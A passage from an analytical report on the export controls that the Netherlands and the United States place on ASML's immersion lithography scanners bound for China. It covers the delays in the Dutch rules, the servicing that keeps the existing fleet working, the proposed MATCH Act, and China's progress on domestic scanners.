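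Responsibility for the delay therefore differs by machine. For the NXT:2000i and later, the Dutch government was mostly responsible for the 11-month delay, although Washington chose to wait for an allied rule. For the NXT:1980i, the United States took no action for the first year and then restricted only advanced fabs. The Dutch government took another ten months to bring the machine under its own licensing. Neither government adopted the country-wide refusal in History B.

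### The Dutch case for its pace and scope

On 1 December 2022, the Dutch government first set out its response to the American rules, in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), a lower-house document series. The letter contains no new controls. In it, the government describes the American measures as affecting Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff, and prioritises removing uncertainty for those companies. Export decisions on chip technology already had to serve three aims the cabinet adopted in December 2020: preventing unwanted end uses such as military ones, avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies, and preserving Dutch technological leadership.

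By 8 March 2023 the cabinet had decided to act, and in its letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) it explained why it wanted a national list. The government would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. But the group decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block new controls. European Union law allows a member state to control additional goods itself for reasons of public security or human rights. The government therefore had to justify controlling each machine by its possible military use and could not simply aim to hold back a Chinese industry.

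The legal route explains the rule's form better than its timing. In its March letter, the government called for controlling the technology as soon as possible, but the order took effect almost six months later, partly to give companies time to adapt. In September 2024, the government used the same legal power to extend the rule overnight. If the first order had taken effect on the day of the March letter, the gap for the newer scanners would have been five months instead of 11, and far fewer would have left the Netherlands without a licence.

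The government also defended the list's narrow, "surgical" scope, which was meant to avoid disrupting trade in ordinary chips or putting Dutch companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. Schreinemacher (2023) told parliament that trade between the Netherlands and China was worth €73 billion in 2021, and access to the Chinese market remained important to Dutch companies. Some MPs thought even the existing restrictions went too far. Domino Theory reports that after the American rules of 2023, members complained that the country's "economic jewels are being thrown away".

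The concern for ordinary trade was reasonable, since most of the scanners China bought seem to have gone to fabs that make older chips or memory. The government's explanation for adding the NXT:1980i later is less convincing. Klever attributed the change to "progressive insight" that older scanners were relevant to advanced chips with military uses. But ASML had launched the NXT:1980Di for multi-patterning in 2015, and SMIC's 7 nm-class chip was publicly known by July 2022, so the government could have known this before it wrote its first list.

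Case-by-case review is harder to reconcile with the stricter histories. When Eppink asked why the government did not draw a clear line, Schreinemacher answered that the risk of unwanted use differs between transactions, even with the same country. In October 2024 the government went further and said, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, that its policy was solely to control exports, not to limit them. Under that policy, an earlier rule for the NXT:1980i would probably have let most of the 28 nm orders through. History B would have required the Dutch government to refuse sales it considered harmless, and it was no more willing to do so in 2024 than in 2022.

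## Whether the machines already in China can still be constrained

A government could still reduce what the scanners already in China produce by stopping ASML from servicing them. A scanner needs its manufacturer's help for as long as it runs, and ASML still services most of its machines in China. The critics' fourth premise, that nobody can undo the loss once the scanners have reached China, is therefore wrong if taken literally, though a service ban could not erase what SMIC's engineers have learned about multi-patterning. It is harder to say how long a ban would stay effective while Chinese companies learn to repair scanners and build their own.

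### What keeps a scanner working

Several parts of an immersion scanner wear out or drift. The 193 nm light comes from an excimer laser that fires electrical discharges through gas, and these slowly erode its chamber and optics. The stages that carry the wafers have to stay accurate to within a few nanometres, so engineers recalibrate them regularly. ASML supplies software updates, diagnoses faults and carries out the maintenance its machines need about every six months.

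A scanner also needs a coater track, a machine that spreads resist on each wafer before exposure and develops it afterwards. Few companies make tracks, resists or the scanner's main components, and Chinese suppliers are well behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*:

| What the fab needs | Main suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
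|---|---|---|
| 193 nm laser | Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton and Coherent, with over 80% of the market | RSLaser has a prototype for 90 and 65 nm-class machines |
| Projection lens | Zeiss, ASML's only supplier since 1983 | No proven equivalent |
| Coater track | Tokyo Electron, with about 90% | Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is aiming for 14 nm |
| Immersion resist | Mostly four Japanese companies | Under 1% of the market |

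A ban on ASML's services could also cut off parts for Cymer's lasers, but not resist or tracks, which come mostly from Japan.

### What ASML may still service

Van Gerven (2026) reports in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that the United States bars its toolmakers from servicing restricted equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, while the Dutch government still allows servicing and repair on Chinese soil. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML is allowed to keep machines running but not to install upgrades that would improve their performance beyond narrow limits.

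American rules already affect some of the servicing, because some spare parts come from the United States. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company could service its restricted machines, "but not with U.S. content". *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes him as adding that this affected only "a limited number of systems".

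Washington pressed the Dutch government to go further in 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported in April. By August the Dutch government was ready to agree and let the licences for servicing ASML's best immersion scanners expire at the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report described by van Gerven (2024) in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*. Since ASML was still servicing machines in China in 2026, either officials renewed the licences or the change affected only the newest scanners at a few fabs.

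### How fast performance would fall

Forecasts of how soon losing ASML's service would affect Chinese fabs range from six months to a year and a half. The shortest, from Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, is for a much wider cut-off. CNAS expected serious damage within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site, gives the longest forecast. It predicts that yields would be falling within 12 to 18 months but gives no source.

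Any loss of accuracy would affect advanced production lines first. When a wafer moves between machines, the NXT:1980Di only just meets ASML's overlay requirement for 7 nm chips, so it has no room to drift. Keeping each wafer on one machine restores some margin but causes delays. A 28 nm line can tolerate larger errors.

On the other hand, the advanced lines need only a small part of the fleet. More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That number is plausible for immersion scanners but too low for all DUV machines. China's 7 nm-class production needs 12 to 36 immersion scanners, depending on the estimate of its capacity. Even at the higher estimate, China could in principle lose seven of every eight immersion scanners and still have enough. If half of the fleet failed every year and the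 government moved the best survivors to the advanced lines, the shortage would not begin for about three years.

Moving machines to SMIC would reduce output at China's other chipmakers. CXMT, the memory maker, was on course to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and it relies on immersion multi-patterning because it has no EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing would have to choose between memory and processors, both of which go into AI chips. If each company could use only its own scanners, SMIC's advanced output would fall much sooner.

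### Repairs without ASML

Chinese fabs already do some work on their ASML machines without ASML's help. According to Tom's Hardware, they have bought replacement or improved wafer stages, optical parts and sensors from other suppliers, and fit them with help from outside engineers. Some of these upgrades go beyond what ASML may legally do. Tom's Hardware also describes the use of grey-market parts as preparation for a servicing ban.

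This is good evidence that Chinese engineers can improve individual machines, but weaker evidence that they could keep hundreds running at full accuracy, because ASML still maintains most of the fleet. Grey-market parts may also be hard to get in quantity if they come from second-hand machines.

Nobody has published how many spare parts Chinese fabs hold. Unused scanners could provide some. According to IO+, which again gives no source, CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Zhao Haijun's remark that SMIC had bought key equipment early and might not be able to use it yet suggests that SMIC may also have unused machines. Fabs can take a stage or a laser from an idle scanner to repair a working one, but those parts will eventually wear out too.

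### Sales that continue in 2026

The fleet in China is still growing. But China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 33% in 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). ASML expects about 20% for the whole year, which would require a share above 20% in the second half.

China's spending is falling much less over the year than its share of ASML's sales, because the company's sales elsewhere are growing fast. In July ASML forecast total sales of €43–45 billion for 2026. If China accounts for 20% of that, it will spend €8.6–9.0 billion, compared with about €9.5 billion in 2025. Some reports apply the 20% to system sales alone, in which case China would spend about €6.6 billion on machines, roughly a fifth less than in 2025.

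Nearly all the immersion scanners among those machines must be versions of the NXT:1980i, since ASML has not expected licences for the newer models since January 2024. ASML now ships the NXT:1980Fi to China at $30–45 million each, according to *China DUV Risks For ASML*, a post on the investor's blog helioscapitalpartner. At that price, about 80 scanners would have brought in some €2–3 billion in 2025, or between a quarter and two fifths of ASML's system sales to China. The true share is probably higher, because the remaining €5–6 billion would be a lot to spend on dry machines and measuring tools.

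China imported 95 DUV systems in 2025, according to a Hong Kong news agency cited by TrendForce. If that count covers only immersion scanners, it fits the estimate of 70 to 100 based on ASML's revenue. If it also includes dry machines, China imported fewer than 95 immersion scanners.

In April 2026 John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee warned Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to begin shipping some of its DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

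### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act would end these sales and make servicing much harder. Its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so it would remove the overlay limits that separate the NXT:1980i from later models in Dutch law. Officials would have to apply a policy of denial to exports to anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned fabs.

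The bill would also impose stricter rules on SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and their affiliates, restricting sales and servicing of nearly all chipmaking equipment at their fabs. The rules would cover any fab that one of these companies has ever controlled or that makes chips at its direction. This would make it harder for Huawei to use a partner with a different name, or for SMIC to send advanced wafers over a bridge to an unrestricted building. Servicing includes installation, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice, even by phone.

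American officials would first ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls. If those countries did not do so within 150 days, the United States would have to extend its jurisdiction to their machines. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days. The act would expire after five years.

The grace period could allow stockpiling, as the long notice before the 2023 Dutch rule did. With the extension, buyers would have up to eight months after the act became law. To grant it, officials would have to confirm that it served national security despite the risk of stockpiling, and report what they had done to reduce that risk. But Chinese buyers have known about the bill since April 2026, so they could have started ordering well before any deadline.

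The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to include the measure in the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it, along with two bills on AI chips. His was the last approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

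Faisal also reports that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. The effect would depend on how readily BIS granted that permission, and it has often approved applications to supply listed Chinese companies.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it was too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026).

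### The argument over the bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to restrict everyone who can supply the same machine. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, argues that the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls. Senate Democrats point to a second gap, which lets Chinese companies buy through subsidiaries and front companies. Both complaints are mainly about the scope of the controls, so Congress can still act on them.

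Moolenaar also has a commercial argument for the Dutch. He told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and would eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+. If he is right, continued sales would earn ASML money now but would not preserve its business in China.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making the decision. In November 2026 its foreign ministry said each country should set its own export rules and called measures reaching beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, according to Quell. The cabinet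 was working with Brussels against the US bill while preparing for it to pass.

The objection about sovereignty doesn't depend on whether a ban would work. The Dutch government still prefers to judge applications case by case, but it could impose the same rules itself if it thought they were justified.

ASML's possible losses are large but uncertain. According to IO+, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. The revenue loss would be about €4.7 billion, based on 2025 revenue. IO+ says the usual estimate of service revenue at risk is only $1–1.5 billion, and that the loss could reach up to $9 billion if ASML lost all its Chinese sales. Dassen's percentages therefore probably include some lost machine sales.

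Under new Chinese rules from 2026, a foreign company that abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment. Any decision ASML makes about servicing a Chinese customer's machine could therefore break either American or Chinese law. China might also retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials to Europe and the United States.

### China's own immersion scanners

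China has begun building a few immersion scanners of its own. In July 2026 The Information reported plans for about five machines that year and 20 in 2027, and Reuters named the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023. The company took over engineers from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, and SMEE, the older state-owned scanner maker. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first machines for testing rather than volume production.

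SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025. The Financial Times compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. The new machines are reportedly suited to making 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Nobody has published their overlay or speed, so it is impossible to tell whether SMIC could use them to make 7 nm-class chips at a useful yield. They trail ASML's machines in performance, reliability and build quality, according to the report described in HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

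Chinese-made lithography machines still rely on important foreign components, mostly from Japan, and supplier delays have limited production in 2026 to about five machines. Even 20 Chinese machines in 2027 would replace only about a quarter of those China bought from ASML in 2025. ASML plans to expand its capacity to produce immersion machines by 30% in 2027.

But SMIC's advanced lines would not need a full replacement. If each Chinese scanner did half the work of an ASML one, 20 of them could support about 17,000 wafers a month, nearly as many as Nikkei estimated China was making at 7 nm and below. The scanners would have to be accurate, reliable and working soon after delivery, which is a lot to expect of a first production model.

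Earlier Chinese announcements are a reason for caution. According to Tom's Hardware, an SMEE shareholder claimed in late 2023 that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then later retracted the claim. In April 2026 SMEE advertised an immersion scanner for 10 nm chips and said the scanner was already in mass production, but the report van Gerven described gave no specifications.

### Do export curbs speed up substitution?

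In October 2026 Dassen said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a fab that can buy a reliable scanner has little reason to accept a worse one. helioscapitalpartner estimates that a Chinese machine would cost a fab about $322 million a year in lost output, even if the machine were free. The figure depends on the author's assumptions, but lost production can easily cost more than a scanner.

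China wanted to build its own machines long before the controls. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, reportedly aimed for domestic immersion scanners by 2025. SMEE built a prototype of a less capable dry scanner in 2011, and RSLaser shipped a Chinese excimer laser in 2018 under a national programme. If the 2015 target was real, China would still have wanted its own machines even if it could have bought as many as it liked from ASML.

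Progress seems to have sped up after the controls began. SMEE's 2011 prototype never led to sustained commercial sales, during years when Chinese fabs could buy from ASML. Aishengna was founded less than a year after the American rules and was building immersion scanners within three years. Across all chipmaking equipment, Chinese suppliers' share of purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway, because China was already spending heavily on the industry.

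The differences between types of equipment only partly support ASML's claim. In 2025, Chinese suppliers had more than 40% of the domestic market for etching and deposition tools, where American restrictions applied from the start, but only 18% for lithography, where ASML could still sell many machines. This gap could mean that restrictions encouraged substitution, but scanners are also harder to build. China still has only a prototype EUV machine, even though EUV has been under the longest and most complete ban.

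Further curbs would probably do less than the first ones did to push China toward making its own scanners. Delays at Japanese suppliers, not weak demand, limited Chinese scanner production in 2026. Since the end of 2025, China has also required new fab capacity to get at least half its equipment from domestic suppliers, so local toolmakers have a market even while ASML is selling. A ban would also immediately deprive China of far more scanners than it would be likely to add to domestic production. China would lose about 80 immersion scanners a year from ASML, while doubling the domestic target for 2027 would add only 20.

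Critics quoted by IO+ expect Chinese chipmakers to respond to a servicing ban by taking apart and copying the scanners they have. Some engineers in China are already doing this, so a ban might mainly make more machines and people available for the work.

### How long a servicing ban would keep its force

If Congress passed the MATCH Act at the end of December 2026 with a strict servicing rule, the allied deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. Based on published estimates, the effects on Chinese fabs would become serious between late 2027 and early 2029. Stockpiled parts and idle scanners could delay this.

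Forecasts for Chinese replacements vary widely. UBS expects China to make immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese industry group, told the state-run Global Times that domestic machines would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm chips later, between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035, according to Tom's Hardware.

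These forecasts may refer to different machines. China could make many scanners good enough for 28 nm chips years before it can make one accurate and reliable enough for 7 nm-class production. The 28 nm scanners would still weaken a servicing ban, because fabs making less advanced chips could use them and free their ASML scanners, or parts from them, for the advanced lines.

A strict ban that started in 2027 would therefore probably be strongest from about 2028 until the early 2030s. It could be much weaker from the start if Chinese technicians are already better at repairs than American analysts think, and a lenient licensing policy could leave it with little effect. Its effect would last longer if Japan also withheld components for Chinese scanners. The act's five-year limit would end the ban around the end of 2031. If the AI Futures Project's median is right, that would be more than three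 years before China had a scanner to replace ASML's.
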